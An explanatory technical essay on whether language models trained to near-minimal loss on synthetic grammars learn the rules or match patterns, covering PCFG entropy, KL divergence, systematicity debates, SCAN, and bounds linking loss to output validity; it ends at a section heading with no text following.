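# Low training loss on synthetic grammars: have language models learned the rules or matched patterns?

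## What is a synthetic grammar, and what does training loss on it measure?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. The loss is the average penalty for giving those tokens too little probability. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes each prediction from all the earlier tokens together.

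A synthetic grammar is an artificial language that researchers define with a short list of rules and their probabilities, then use to generate training text. Small transformers often reach nearly the lowest possible loss on this text. Whether this shows that they have learned the rules, or only matched frequent patterns in the training text, depends first on what the loss measures.

### Rules, derivations and recursion

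A synthetic grammar is usually a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. Terminals are the tokens that appear in finished strings, and nonterminals are placeholders that the rules replace. Each rule replaces one nonterminal with a sequence of symbols, and the probabilities of all the rules for the same nonterminal add up to 1. To generate a string, one begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing nonterminals, choosing each rule at random according to its probability, until only terminals remain. This series of replacements is called a derivation. A parse tree is a diagram of the derivation, with each nonterminal above the symbols that replaced it. A string is valid if some derivation produces it, however improbable the string is.

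A rule is "context-free" if it applies to its nonterminal regardless of the surrounding symbols. *P(Expression|Grammar)* (Primožič, Todorovski and Petković, 2022) gives the spelling maxim "i before e except after c" as a counterexample, because it depends on the preceding letter. A context-free rule can be recursive, meaning that the nonterminal on its left also appears on its right. Recursion lets a few rules generate infinitely many strings, with phrases nested inside other phrases, which is why linguists and computer scientists use these grammars to describe programming languages and much of the syntax of natural languages.

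PCFGs are useful for studying language models because one can compute the exact probability of any string and of any next token. By contrast, nobody knows the true probability distribution of English. A model's loss on English text gives only an upper bound on how unpredictable English is, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes, so a given loss could come from a nearly perfect model or a mediocre one.

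Computing the true probability of a next token takes some work because many derivations may share the same beginning. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) describes the standard method and speeds it up. The standard method first fills in a table with the probability that each nonterminal produces each stretch of the string, building long stretches out of short ones. It then uses the table to compute the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all valid strings that begin in a given way. The true probability of a next token is the prefix probability with the token added, divided by the prefix probability without it.

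Researchers can also choose how difficult a synthetic grammar is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted strings in which a token could depend on another hundreds of tokens earlier, and in which the structure of a short stretch could not be determined from that stretch alone. A grammar derived from a standard collection of parsed English sentences was too easy, because its sentences averaged 28 tokens and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. So they designed their own grammars, whose strings run to several hundred tokens.

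### The Nested Parentheses grammar

A much smaller grammar is enough to show how all this works. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, call it Nested Parentheses, and they used it to test a small transformer on strings far deeper than it was likely to meet in training. It has three terminals (the two parentheses and the letter a), two nonterminals (L0, the start symbol, and L1) and four rules:

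```
L0 → ( L1 )    probability 0.7
L0 → L0 L0     probability 0.3
L1 → ( L1 )    probability 0.8
L1 → a         probability 0.2
```

The grammar derives the string ((a)) in three steps. L0 becomes (L1) with probability 0.7. The L1 inside becomes (L1) with probability 0.8, which gives ((L1)). That L1 becomes a with probability 0.2. No other derivation produces ((a)), so its probability is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.112.

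A second string, (a)(((a))), requires the branching rule, which turns L0 into L0 L0 with probability 0.3. The left L0 becomes (L1) and then (a), with probability 0.7 × 0.2. The right L0 becomes (L1), then ((L1)), then (((L1))), then (((a))), with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2. The string's probability is the product of all three, about 0.0038.

Every valid string is a row of one or more units like these, each a single a wrapped in matching parentheses. Nesting depth at any point is the number of parentheses still open, and the depth of a unit is the number of pairs around its a. The outermost pair is always present, and each further pair needs one more use of the rule with probability 0.8, so a unit reaches depth $d$ or more with probability $0.8^{d-1}$. The depth equals the number of times L1 is rewritten until it becomes a. Each rewriting has a 0.2 chance of being the last, so the mean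 depth is 1/0.2 = 5. A unit of depth $d$ has $d$ opening parentheses, one a and $d$ closing parentheses, for a total of $2d+1$ tokens.

| Depth of unit | Tokens | Probability of reaching at least this depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 101 | about 1 in 56,000 |
| 100 | 201 | about 1 in 4 billion |

So a training set with a million units would contain around 18 that reach depth 50 and almost certainly none that reach depth 100, although the grammar allows both.

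Within a unit, the true next-token probabilities are easy to read off the rules. An opening parenthesis is followed by another with probability 0.8 or by the a with probability 0.2, and after the a, only closing parentheses are possible until every parenthesis has closed. Between units, the probability that the string ends depends on how many units it already has. It is 0.7 after the first unit, 0.49 after the second and about 0.40 after the third, because a string with several units probably came from a derivation that branched often and has more units pending. The prefix computation gives these values correctly, while a quick look at the rules can wrongly suggest 0.7 after every unit.

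### From probabilities to loss

Write $P(s)$ for the probability that the grammar gives to a string $s$, and $Q(s)$ for the probability that the model gives to it. The model's penalty on that string is $-\log Q(s)$. With logarithms to base 2 the penalty comes in bits: a token that the model thought had probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token at 1/4 costs two, and a token at 1 costs nothing. The loss is the average penalty over strings from the grammar,

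$$\text{loss} = \sum_s P(s)\,\bigl(-\log Q(s)\bigr).$$

Even a perfect model pays something, since nobody can foresee random choices. If $Q$ equals $P$ exactly, the loss becomes the entropy of the grammar,

$$H(P) = \sum_s P(s)\,\bigl(-\log P(s)\bigr),$$

the standard measure of how unpredictable a random source is. What an imperfect model pays on top of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the grammar's distribution to the model's,

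$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

The relation between the three follows in one line. For any single string, $-\log Q(s)$ is the sum of $-\log P(s)$ and $\log (P(s)/Q(s))$, and averaging both sides over the grammar's strings gives

$$\text{loss} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Schulz and colleagues prove the same identity (their printed definition of entropy is missing a minus sign, but this doesn't affect the result). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree on every string. No model's average loss can therefore be lower than the entropy. The KL divergence is the model's excess loss, which is the only part that training can change.

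The nesting choices show how large the floor is. Each time L1 comes up for rewriting, the grammar makes an 0.8/0.2 choice, and the entropy of one such choice is

$$0.8 \times 0.322 + 0.2 \times 2.322 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

A unit involves five nesting choices on average, so its nesting has an entropy of about 3.6 bits. Suppose a model has everything right except that it gives a further opening parenthesis a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8. Its excess loss is about 0.037 bits per nesting choice. An average string has 1.75 units, and therefore 8.75 nesting choices, so the excess loss is about 0.32 bits per string.

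There are two ways to measure excess loss. The first is to measure the loss on a sample of strings and subtract the floor. The second is to compute the KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's at every position, then take the average. This is less noisy because it does not depend on which token happened to come next. Allen-Zhu and Li used the second method on 20,000 strings from each of their grammars. Strings from the hardest grammar carry roughly 268 bits of entropy and have a median length of about 250 tokens. On this grammar, a transformer the size of GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model from 2019), with attention based on the relative positions of tokens, had an excess loss of about 0.0004 per token, less than a thousandth of the floor. The same architecture with GPT-2's original position encoding had an excess loss of about 0.0046, roughly ten times as high.

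### Why the floor counts strings and not derivations

For whole strings there is a trap in computing the floor. A PCFG's rules give a quick formula for the entropy of its derivations, which Moscoso del Prado Martín (2024), in *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora*, sets out in matrix form. The idea is that the entropy starting from a nonterminal equals the entropy of its own choice of rule plus the entropies of whatever nonterminals that rule brings in, weighted by how many of each it brings in on average. For L1 this gives $h_1 = 0.722 + 0.8\,h_1$, hence 3.61 bits, as before. L0's own choice, between 0.7 and 0.3, has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and L0 brings in 0.6 new L0s and 0.7 L1s on average. So

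$$h_0 = 0.881 + 0.6\,h_0 + 0.7 \times 3.61,$$

which comes to about 8.52 bits.

But a language model never sees derivations. It sees strings, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the parse trees that produce it, the definition that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives. One or two units have a single tree. Three units have two: the first L0 can split so that its left half becomes two units, or so that its right half does. Primožič and colleagues work through the same case with a grammar that has only the rules S → S S and S → x, where a row of three x's also has two trees of equal probability. Four units have five trees, five units have fourteen, and the count keeps climbing. Part of the 8.52 bits is thus the randomness of choosing among trees that all yield the same string. (Schulz and colleagues describe all the grammars in their experiments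 as unambiguous, meaning one tree per string. The rule L0 → L0 L0 makes this one an exception.)

The floor for strings excludes that randomness. The number of units and the depth of each completely specify a Nested Parentheses string. The number of units has an entropy of about 1.59 bits, and the depths add 1.75 × 3.61, or about 6.32 bits, for a total of 7.91 bits per string. A string takes about 20 predictions on average, including the prediction that it has ended, so the floor is 0.39 bits per token. Anyone who used 8.52 bits per string as the floor would find that a perfect model beat it by 0.61 bits, and might well mistake a flawed model for a perfect one.

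### Training loss and loss on fresh strings

The loss discussed so far is an average over every string the grammar can produce, weighted by probability. The loss reported during training is usually an average over the strings in the training set. Mitropolsky (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Grammars*, a lecture on the same project, explains the usual justification, which is that the average over the sample tends to the average over the grammar as the number of strings grows. For a model fixed in advance, this follows from the law of large numbers. But a trained model's parameters were chosen using that same sample, so they can fit accidents of the sample.

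Suppose a "model" is just a table of 100 strings drawn from Nested Parentheses, listed with their frequencies. Its loss on those 100 strings is at most $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, well below the floor of 7.91. Its loss on fresh strings from the same grammar is infinite, because some will eventually be missing from the table, and it gives those probability zero. The low loss on the original strings reflects a known statistical bias. Moscoso del Prado Martín points out that entropy estimates based on observed frequencies are too low, and that the error can be large for grammars because they keep producing rare structures. A neural network does not give any string a probability of exactly zero, but it can still partly memorize its training strings and have a lower loss on them than on fresh ones.

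How much a model can memorise depends on its size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers on uniformly random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so the models could lower the training loss only by storing the strings. They could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, the models memorised until this capacity was full. When the data exceeded it, they memorised less of particular texts and learned reusable patterns instead. At that rate, a transformer with 10,000 parameters, about the size of the one that Schulz and colleagues list for a five-token vocabulary, could store about 36,000 bits, or around 4,500 Nested Parentheses strings. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, since the smallest model Morris and colleagues measured had about 80,000 parameters. Still, it suggests that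 such a transformer could memorise all of a training set of a few hundred strings, but only a small fraction of a set of a million.

When a model never sees the same sample twice, its training loss matches its loss on fresh strings, up to sampling noise, because the loss on each batch is measured before the model updates on it. Allen-Zhu and Li drew new strings for every training step, 4.9 billion tokens in all, and more new strings for testing. They also tried a fixed set of 100 million tokens and reached similar conclusions, as one would expect if the set is too big to memorise. Schulz and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, and relied on small models, weight decay and dropout to discourage memorising.

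A "fresh" test string is newly drawn, but it may still have appeared in training. The string (a) alone makes up 14 percent of the strings that Nested Parentheses generates, so a fresh test sample contains many strings that appeared repeatedly in training. Allen-Zhu and Li use strings so long that a test string almost certainly never appeared in training.

Excess loss on fresh strings is therefore the quantity to measure, and with a synthetic grammar it can be measured precisely enough to tell a very good model from a perfect one. But it is an average over the strings that the grammar tends to produce. Mitropolsky asked in the lecture whether language models "know" the structure of the grammars they train on, even when their training accuracy is perfect. Schulz and colleagues ask whether models that have minimised their loss on a PCFG "truly know, or can generalize, the rules of the CFG".

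## What would count as learning the rules rather than matching patterns?

Schulz and colleagues ask whether a low-loss model truly knows a grammar's rules. The answer depends on what counts as knowing them, which philosophers and psychologists were debating decades before transformers existed. Experimenters later turned parts of that debate into tests, but people still disagree about the results, partly because "learning the rules" can mean several things.

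### Systematicity and the connectionist reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity, and contrasted it with memorising a phrase book, where one can learn any entry without learning the rest. They explained it by arguing that the two sentences have the same parts, and that a speaker's mental representations of them must have the same parts too.

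They were criticising connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. They argued that such a network infers A from "A and B" through a link that grew strong because the two often occurred together in training, so nothing makes the inference carry over to "C and D". A symbol-processing machine can instead take any expression of the form "P and Q" and write down P. This works for every new case, however complicated P and Q are, because the machine responds to the expression's form.

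Two related ideas, compositionality and productivity, come up throughout the debate. Compositionality means that a word contributes about the same meaning wherever it appears, which is why the two sentences about John and the girl are close in meaning as well as in form. Productivity is the ability to handle indefinitely many new expressions, of any complexity. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already denied that productivity was essential to human thought, since people get lost in sentences as short as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such failures reflect limited memory, and that people easily follow other recursive sentences, like the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

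Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had been building structured representations into networks for years, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Others offered specific networks as counterexamples, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. Part of the difficulty was that the challenge posed a dilemma, spelled out by McLaughlin (2009) in *Systematicity redux*: a network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is no alternative to the symbolic theory. For someone studying synthetic grammars, the second outcome would be a success, because a trained network that implements the grammar's rules has learned them.

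### SCAN: an argument becomes a test

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. They trained recurrent networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Recurrent networks read a sequence one word at a time and were the standard choice before transformers.

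Trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network translated 99.8 percent of the rest correctly. Training on only 4 percent still gave about 93 percent accuracy. But most of the test commands joined two shorter commands with "and" or "after", and the shorter commands had usually appeared in training. The network could therefore succeed by recombining familiar commands, which Lake and Baroni called a "mix-and-match" strategy.

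They then trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right, mostly on the shortest of the new sequences. Providing the correct output length in advance raised this to 60.2 percent, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. In a third test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, alongside many combinations such as "run twice", and the networks failed badly on combinations with "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) attributes this to the networks' internal representation of the new verb, which did not end up near those of the known verbs, so the networks could not use it in the same way. That paper also tested new combinations of thoroughly familiar words and confirmed the original conclusion. Convolutional networks, another architecture, later did better, but *Compositionality decomposed*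 (2019) reports that their mistakes were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

The network that did best overall had a training accuracy above 99.5 percent in each key experiment, so its training accuracy could not be used to predict which test it would fail.

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the sceptics' best-known phrase for language models, "stochastic parrots". *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) presents the criticism as the claim that language models experience only the form of text and so may have no access to its meaning. This claim has little force against models trained on synthetic grammars, because a string like ((a)) has no meaning. But the phrase also suggests that a model strings together sequences it has often seen, and a model trained on a synthetic grammar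 could be doing that too.

### Human-like systematicity, and a rebuttal

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reached a much more favourable view of neural networks. They trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small puzzles, called episodes. Each episode has its own invented language, in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The network is given a set of worked examples and must then translate new instructions. Because words change meaning between episodes, the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to infer them from the examples.

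Twenty-five people tried a puzzle of the same kind, and 80.7 percent of their answers exactly followed the rules, compared with 82.4 percent of the network's. When the answer had to be longer than any in the worked examples, people got 72.5 percent right and the network 77.8 percent. On SCAN's "jump" test, this kind of training cut a transformer's error rate from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent.

Some of the resemblance to people was by design. Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate that people make them, and analysed the most systematic of ten training runs. When that network gave its single best answer to each query, it got all of them right. They also reported that the method failed on all of SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. They concluded that it works when a new episode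 resembles the training episodes.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, think this concession doesn't go far enough. Lake and Baroni had counted a validation episode as new if its set of rules did not appear in training. Woydt and colleagues compared only the operations, ignoring the arbitrary words assigned to them, and found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination that had appeared in training. High accuracy could therefore come from remembering combinations of operations and working out which word goes with which operation.

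They also ran the released network ten times on each query. In the three worst episodes (numbers 133, 32 and 122), it succeeded only 41, 52 and 54 percent of the time. In episode 133, one word means "twice" and another means "thrice". Several worked examples make "thrice" clear. Only one example contains "twice", and it applies both words to a single circle, giving six circles. Anyone who understands "thrice" can work out "twice" from this, since three times two is six. The network often treated "twice" as another "thrice", which would give nine circles in that example.

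These are the worst episodes, so they show little about typical performance, but they make it unlikely that the network forms a rule and checks it against the examples, because the check would have caught this mistake. The overlap in operations seems the more serious problem for the 2023 claim. Woydt and colleagues do not report how accuracy on the 21 genuinely new combinations compares with accuracy on the other 179, which would be an obvious next step. Their title says that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, but one network's errors can't establish anything so general. People also got about a fifth of their answers wrong, although Woydt and colleagues would reply that the kind of error matters, because they can accept a model that applies a mistaken assumption consistently but not one that makes erratic mistakes.

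### Three meanings of "internalised the rules"

The two groups also want different kinds of evidence. Lake and Baroni compared the network's behaviour with people's. Woydt and colleagues want either a look at its internal representations or tests that go well beyond the training distribution. A claim that a model has internalised a grammar's rules could mean any of three things:

1. **Exact probabilities.** The model gives every valid string the probability that the grammar gives it.
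2. **Generalisation without evidence.** The model behaves correctly on inputs for which the training data provides no evidence.
3. **Matching computation.** The steps inside the model correspond to the rules, for example through an internal state that plays the part of L1.

The three can differ even in Nested Parentheses. A million training units would almost certainly include none of depth 100, and training on them could produce any of three predictors.

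One predictor counts open parentheses and finished units, and computes the true next-token probabilities from those two counts. It is right for every valid string, however deeply nested. But nothing in it corresponds to the branching rule L0 → L0 L0. Three units in a row can have two different trees, and the predictor builds neither. No test of its behaviour could reveal this, because both trees produce the same string.

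If the predictor gave another opening parenthesis a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would still close every parenthesis correctly at any depth, so in that respect it would generalise far beyond its training data. But it would give the wrong probability to every string in the language.

Another predictor works through the grammar's own rules and keeps the pending symbols in a memory with room for 75 open parentheses. Beyond that it breaks down. A set of a million units has only about a 5 percent chance of containing even one deeper unit, so the training data would rarely expose the problem. Up to its limit the computation matches the rules, but the predictor fails at depth 100. It is a bounded-depth mimic, a predictor that is right up to some nesting depth and wrong beyond it. (Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it has the right knowledge and too little memory.)

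Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argues that a test cannot distinguish a model that learned the rule from one that learned a substitute with the same outputs on the test set. Wei adds that a compiler passes every such test without having learned anything, because a programmer wrote its rules. So it also matters where an ability came from, and finding out requires knowing what evidence the training data contained.

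### A definition of pattern matching

"Pattern matching" is often as vague as "learning the rules". *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely, based on which fragments the training data shows to be interchangeable. The paper considers tasks where every input has the same length and exactly one correct output.

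Their simplest task has two hops. The first two tokens of the input determine a hidden intermediate value, and that value and the third token together determine the output. In symbols, the output is $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$. The learner sees only inputs and outputs, such as these:

```
A B X → R
C D X → R
A B Y → S
C D Y → S
A B Z → T
E F W → Q
```

Suppose A B, C D and E F all have the same hidden value. Then the correct output for both C D Z and E F Z is T. Neither input is in the training data, and a pattern matcher could get only C D Z right.

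The definition has three parts:

- **Functional equivalence.** Two fragments in the same positions are functionally $k$-equivalent if the training data contains at least $k$ contexts where swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged, and none where the swap changes it. A B and C D give the same output before X and before Y, so they are 2-equivalent.
- **The substitution graph.** This graph has a point for every possible input, whether or not it appears in training. A line joins two inputs if one can turn into the other by swapping equivalent fragments. C D Z and A B Z are joined.
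- **$k$-coverage.** An input is in the $k$-coverage of the training data if a path in the graph connects it to at least one training input. C D Z is in the 2-coverage, because A B Z is a training input. It is not in the 3-coverage, because A B and C D share only two contexts.

E F Z is outside coverage for every $k$. The only training input with E F ends in W, and no other pair appears with W, so the training data doesn't show that E F is interchangeable with any other pair. Coverage is stricter than a common standard that would count E F Z as in-distribution because both steps of its computation occur in the training data. The hidden value of E F occurs in the last line, and the combination of that value with Z occurs in the line above.

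Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by these substitutions, so it cannot extend beyond coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so one can compute it before training any model and predict which test inputs a pure pattern matcher will get right.

### What GPT-2 learned from interchangeable fragments

To test these predictions, Chang and colleagues chose the values of $f_1$ and $f_2$ at random for a set of 50 tokens, so that the functions had no regularities of their own. They trained a 96-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 three-token inputs, for up to 50,000 passes through the data. They tested it on new inputs whose two steps had both occurred in training, and on new inputs with at least one step that had not.

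On the first group, accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts. The model got inputs with strong support right early in training, but inputs with weak support lagged behind even after very long training. One supporting context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training inputs, every test input in this group was within 1-coverage, so a learner that needed only one supporting context would have got them all right. GPT-2 needed about 20,000 training inputs to do so.

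On the second group, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. No learner could have done better, because the functions were random and a step that never occurred in training could have any value. The result confirms that Chang and colleagues had designed a task that only pattern matching could solve. It doesn't show what a transformer does when the rules are regular enough to support a guess about unseen steps, as they are in a grammar.

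They also proved that the amount of training data a pattern matcher needs for the two-hop task grows with the number of tokens $n$ like $n^{c}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $c = 2.5 - 0.5/k$ lies between 2 and 2.5. They measured an exponent of 2.26 for this GPT-2, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by nearly five. The exponents for a 68-million-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one were similar, at 2.13 and 2.28, so making the model bigger did not make up for missing data.

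A model that matches patterns in this sense can also compute internally in a way that resembles the rule. In the GPT-2 trained on the two-hop task, pairs of tokens with the same intermediate value $f_1(x_1, x_2)$ had similar internal activations, and the similarity was stronger where more contexts supported it. The network had formed something like the intermediate value, although no training example showed it.

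In a modified version of the task, the second token also affects the output directly, as well as through the hidden value, and this link breaks. Pairs with the same hidden value are then not generally interchangeable unless they also share their second token. GPT-2 did not fully solve this version on the usual training schedule, even when it trained on most of the possible inputs. After 36,000 passes through the data, it reached 96 percent accuracy on new combinations. But it had formed a separate internal state for each combination of hidden value and second token, with no common state for the hidden value itself, so its computation did not match the rule that generated the data.

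### Valid strings without enough evidence

In these experiments, every training input was equally likely. In most other data, some combinations are much rarer, and the fragments in them tend to share few contexts with anything else. Chang and colleagues point out that these rare combinations are in practice outside coverage, even though they belong to the distribution. They suggest this helps explain why language models struggle with rare cases in real text.

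However, a string can be rare and still be within reach of a pattern matcher. Nested Parentheses provides an example, if we loosely extend the idea of coverage to strings of different lengths, which Chang and colleagues leave for future work. Consider a string with two neighbouring units that both reach depth 35. A training set of a million units contains about 500 that deep, but has only about a one in ten chance of containing two of them side by side. A pattern matcher still has plenty of evidence to use, because the deep units in the training set appear beside all sorts of other units, just as shallow ones do. A single unit of depth 100 is harder. The training set almost certainly has nothing that deep, so there is no context in which such a unit, taken whole, has replaced another.

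In a preliminary list, Chang and colleagues describe two further mechanisms that could let a model generalize beyond coverage. One uses general properties of a function. If swapping a function's two inputs never changes its output, a learner that has discovered this can fill in half of the function's table without seeing it. Pattern matching does not allow this inference. They connect this to the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on "A is B" tend to fail at "B is A".

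The other mechanism, shared-operator generalisation, reuses one operation in several places. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same function, what a model learns about it at the first hop also helps at the second. Nested Parentheses seems to call for this mechanism, since the same two rules rewrite L1 at every depth. Recurrent networks have a form of it built in, because they apply the same weights at every step. A standard transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, but different weights in each layer.

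### Is the contrast a false one?

Some researchers reject the choice between rules and patterns. Borchmann defends the view of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that language is everything people say and write, and that a grammar summarizes its most frequent patterns. On this view, rules are high-frequency patterns and exceptions are low-frequency ones, with no sharp line between them, so an error that becomes common enough becomes a rule. Borchmann adds that learning from statistics can involve much more than counting word sequences. A table of word sequences cannot capture the similarity between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs", but a model that represents words by their relations to other words does. Rumelhart had proposed something similar for the mind in 1984, suggesting that a single process produces both rule-like behaviour and exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied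 that nobody denies this of the underlying machinery, since the same neurons carry out both, and that the dispute is about how the mind represents what it processes.

There are good reasons to hold the gradual view. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-2's accuracy rose steadily with the evidence, with no jump when an input first entered coverage. In Nested Parentheses, a pattern can also amount to a rule. Inside a pair of parentheses, replacing either of the fragments a and (a) with the other always gives a valid string. A learner that picks this up from shallow units can start from (a), replace a with (a) 99 times, and arrive at a valid unit of depth 100. This replacement is the rule L1 → (L1) in other words. For validity, at least, the difference between matching the pattern and learning the rule then seems to be only one of wording, though the learner still has to estimate the probability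 of 0.8 by counting.

A synthetic grammar still differs from English in that its rules determine the right answer in every case, including at nesting depths that no training set is likely to reach. In English, one can argue that a sentence with five levels of centre-embedding is neither grammatical nor ungrammatical, because nobody uses such sentences, and so there is no rule for a model to have missed.

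## What does a near-perfect loss guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The loss weights each nesting depth by how often it occurs, so a near-perfect loss proves a lot about typical strings but very little about rare ones. If the grammar is known, one can calculate how much it proves in each case.

### How many of the model's own strings are valid

The test strings all come from the grammar, so the loss never scores an invalid string directly. But a low loss still limits how often the model can produce invalid strings, because the model's probabilities add up to 1 and any probability it gives to invalid strings is taken from the valid ones.

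Let $K$ be the excess loss per string, measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let $v$ be the total probability that the model gives to valid strings. Now sort all strings into two bins, valid and invalid. The grammar puts probability 1 in the valid bin and 0 in the other, while the model puts $v$ and $1-v$. The KL divergence between these two-bin distributions is

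$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{v} + 0 = -\ln v.$$

Merging outcomes into coarser bins can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes among its preliminaries. So $-\ln v$ is at most $K$, which means that

$$v \ge e^{-K}.$$

If $K$ is 0.01, at least 99 percent of the strings the model generates are valid. The guarantee drops to 90 percent if $K$ is 0.1 and to 37 percent if $K$ is 1. It holds only if the data contain no invalid strings. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses the same split into valid and invalid outputs to show that if the reference distribution contains invalid outputs, a model with finite divergence from it must produce some too.

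No better general bound is possible. A model that outputs an invalid string 1 percent of the time, and otherwise samples from the true distribution, gives every valid string 99 percent of its true probability. Its excess loss is therefore $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats.

For many models, though, the true share of valid strings is far above the bound. The predictor that nests with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8 produces only valid strings, but its excess loss is 0.32 bits per string, so the bound guarantees only that about 80 percent of them are valid.

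The gap can be much wider. A bigram model predicts the next token from the previous token alone. On Nested Parentheses, the best possible bigram model has an excess of about 6.4 bits per string, nearly all of it because the previous token doesn't determine whether all the parentheses have closed. About 7 percent of the strings it generates are valid. A predictor that counts parentheses correctly but nests with probability 0.31 instead of 0.8 has the same excess, but all of its strings are valid.

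Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, treat likelihood and validity as separate measures for this reason. One of their examples is a model that generates mathematical formulas using only the last few characters as context. It can avoid mismatched braces by never nesting them and always closing them quickly. This model would fit the data worse than one that nests braces and sometimes fails to close them, but it might be preferable for some purposes.

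### Other properties of the output

The two-bin argument works for any yes-or-no property of a string, such as having more than three units. Total variation distance is the largest gap, over all such properties, between how often the grammar's strings have the property and how often the model's do. Pinsker's inequality, which *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives in squared form, limits this distance:

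$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

With $K = 0.01$ the limit is about 0.07, so the frequency of any property in the model's output can differ from its frequency in the grammar's by at most about 7 percentage points. The limit for validity is tighter, at 1 percentage point, because the grammar's strings are always valid and KL divergence is especially sensitive to departures from certainty.

Once $K$ reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the distance is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. One form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-K}}$, which is tighter than Pinsker's bound when $K$ is above about 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

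A limit of seven percentage points is useful only for common properties. Only about 1 in 40,000 Nested Parentheses strings contains a unit deeper than 50, so a model could stop producing such strings almost entirely and stay well within the limit.

### Per-token figures

All these bounds use the excess per string, but papers often report it per token. Applying the bounds then requires multiplying the per-token excess by the number of predictions in a string, including the end-of-string prediction.

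The correction can be large. On the hardest grammar of Allen-Zhu and Li, the original GPT-2 architecture had an excess of 0.00455 per token. If that were the excess per string, at least 99.5 percent of the model's strings would have to be valid. But the median string has 247 tokens, so the excess per string is roughly 248 × 0.00455, or 1.13. If the logarithms are natural, this guarantees only that about 32 percent of the strings are valid. For the version with relative attention, at 0.00043 per token, the guarantee is about 90 percent. The true proportions may be much higher. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their models' completions follow the rules perfectly most of the time, but they found this by checking the completions against the grammar and could not have inferred it from the loss alone.

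In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove that mixing a small amount of uniformly random text into a model hardly changes its per-token loss but can greatly change the statistics of its long outputs. For 250-token strings, mixing in 1 percent random text raises the loss by only 0.00004 nats per token.

They also measured a related effect in real models. When predicting the next word of its test text, GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. On text it generated itself, the figure rose to 61. This shows that accuracy at single steps can fail to carry over to long outputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a small excess loss, since nobody knows GPT-2's excess loss on real text.

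### Averages and rare strings

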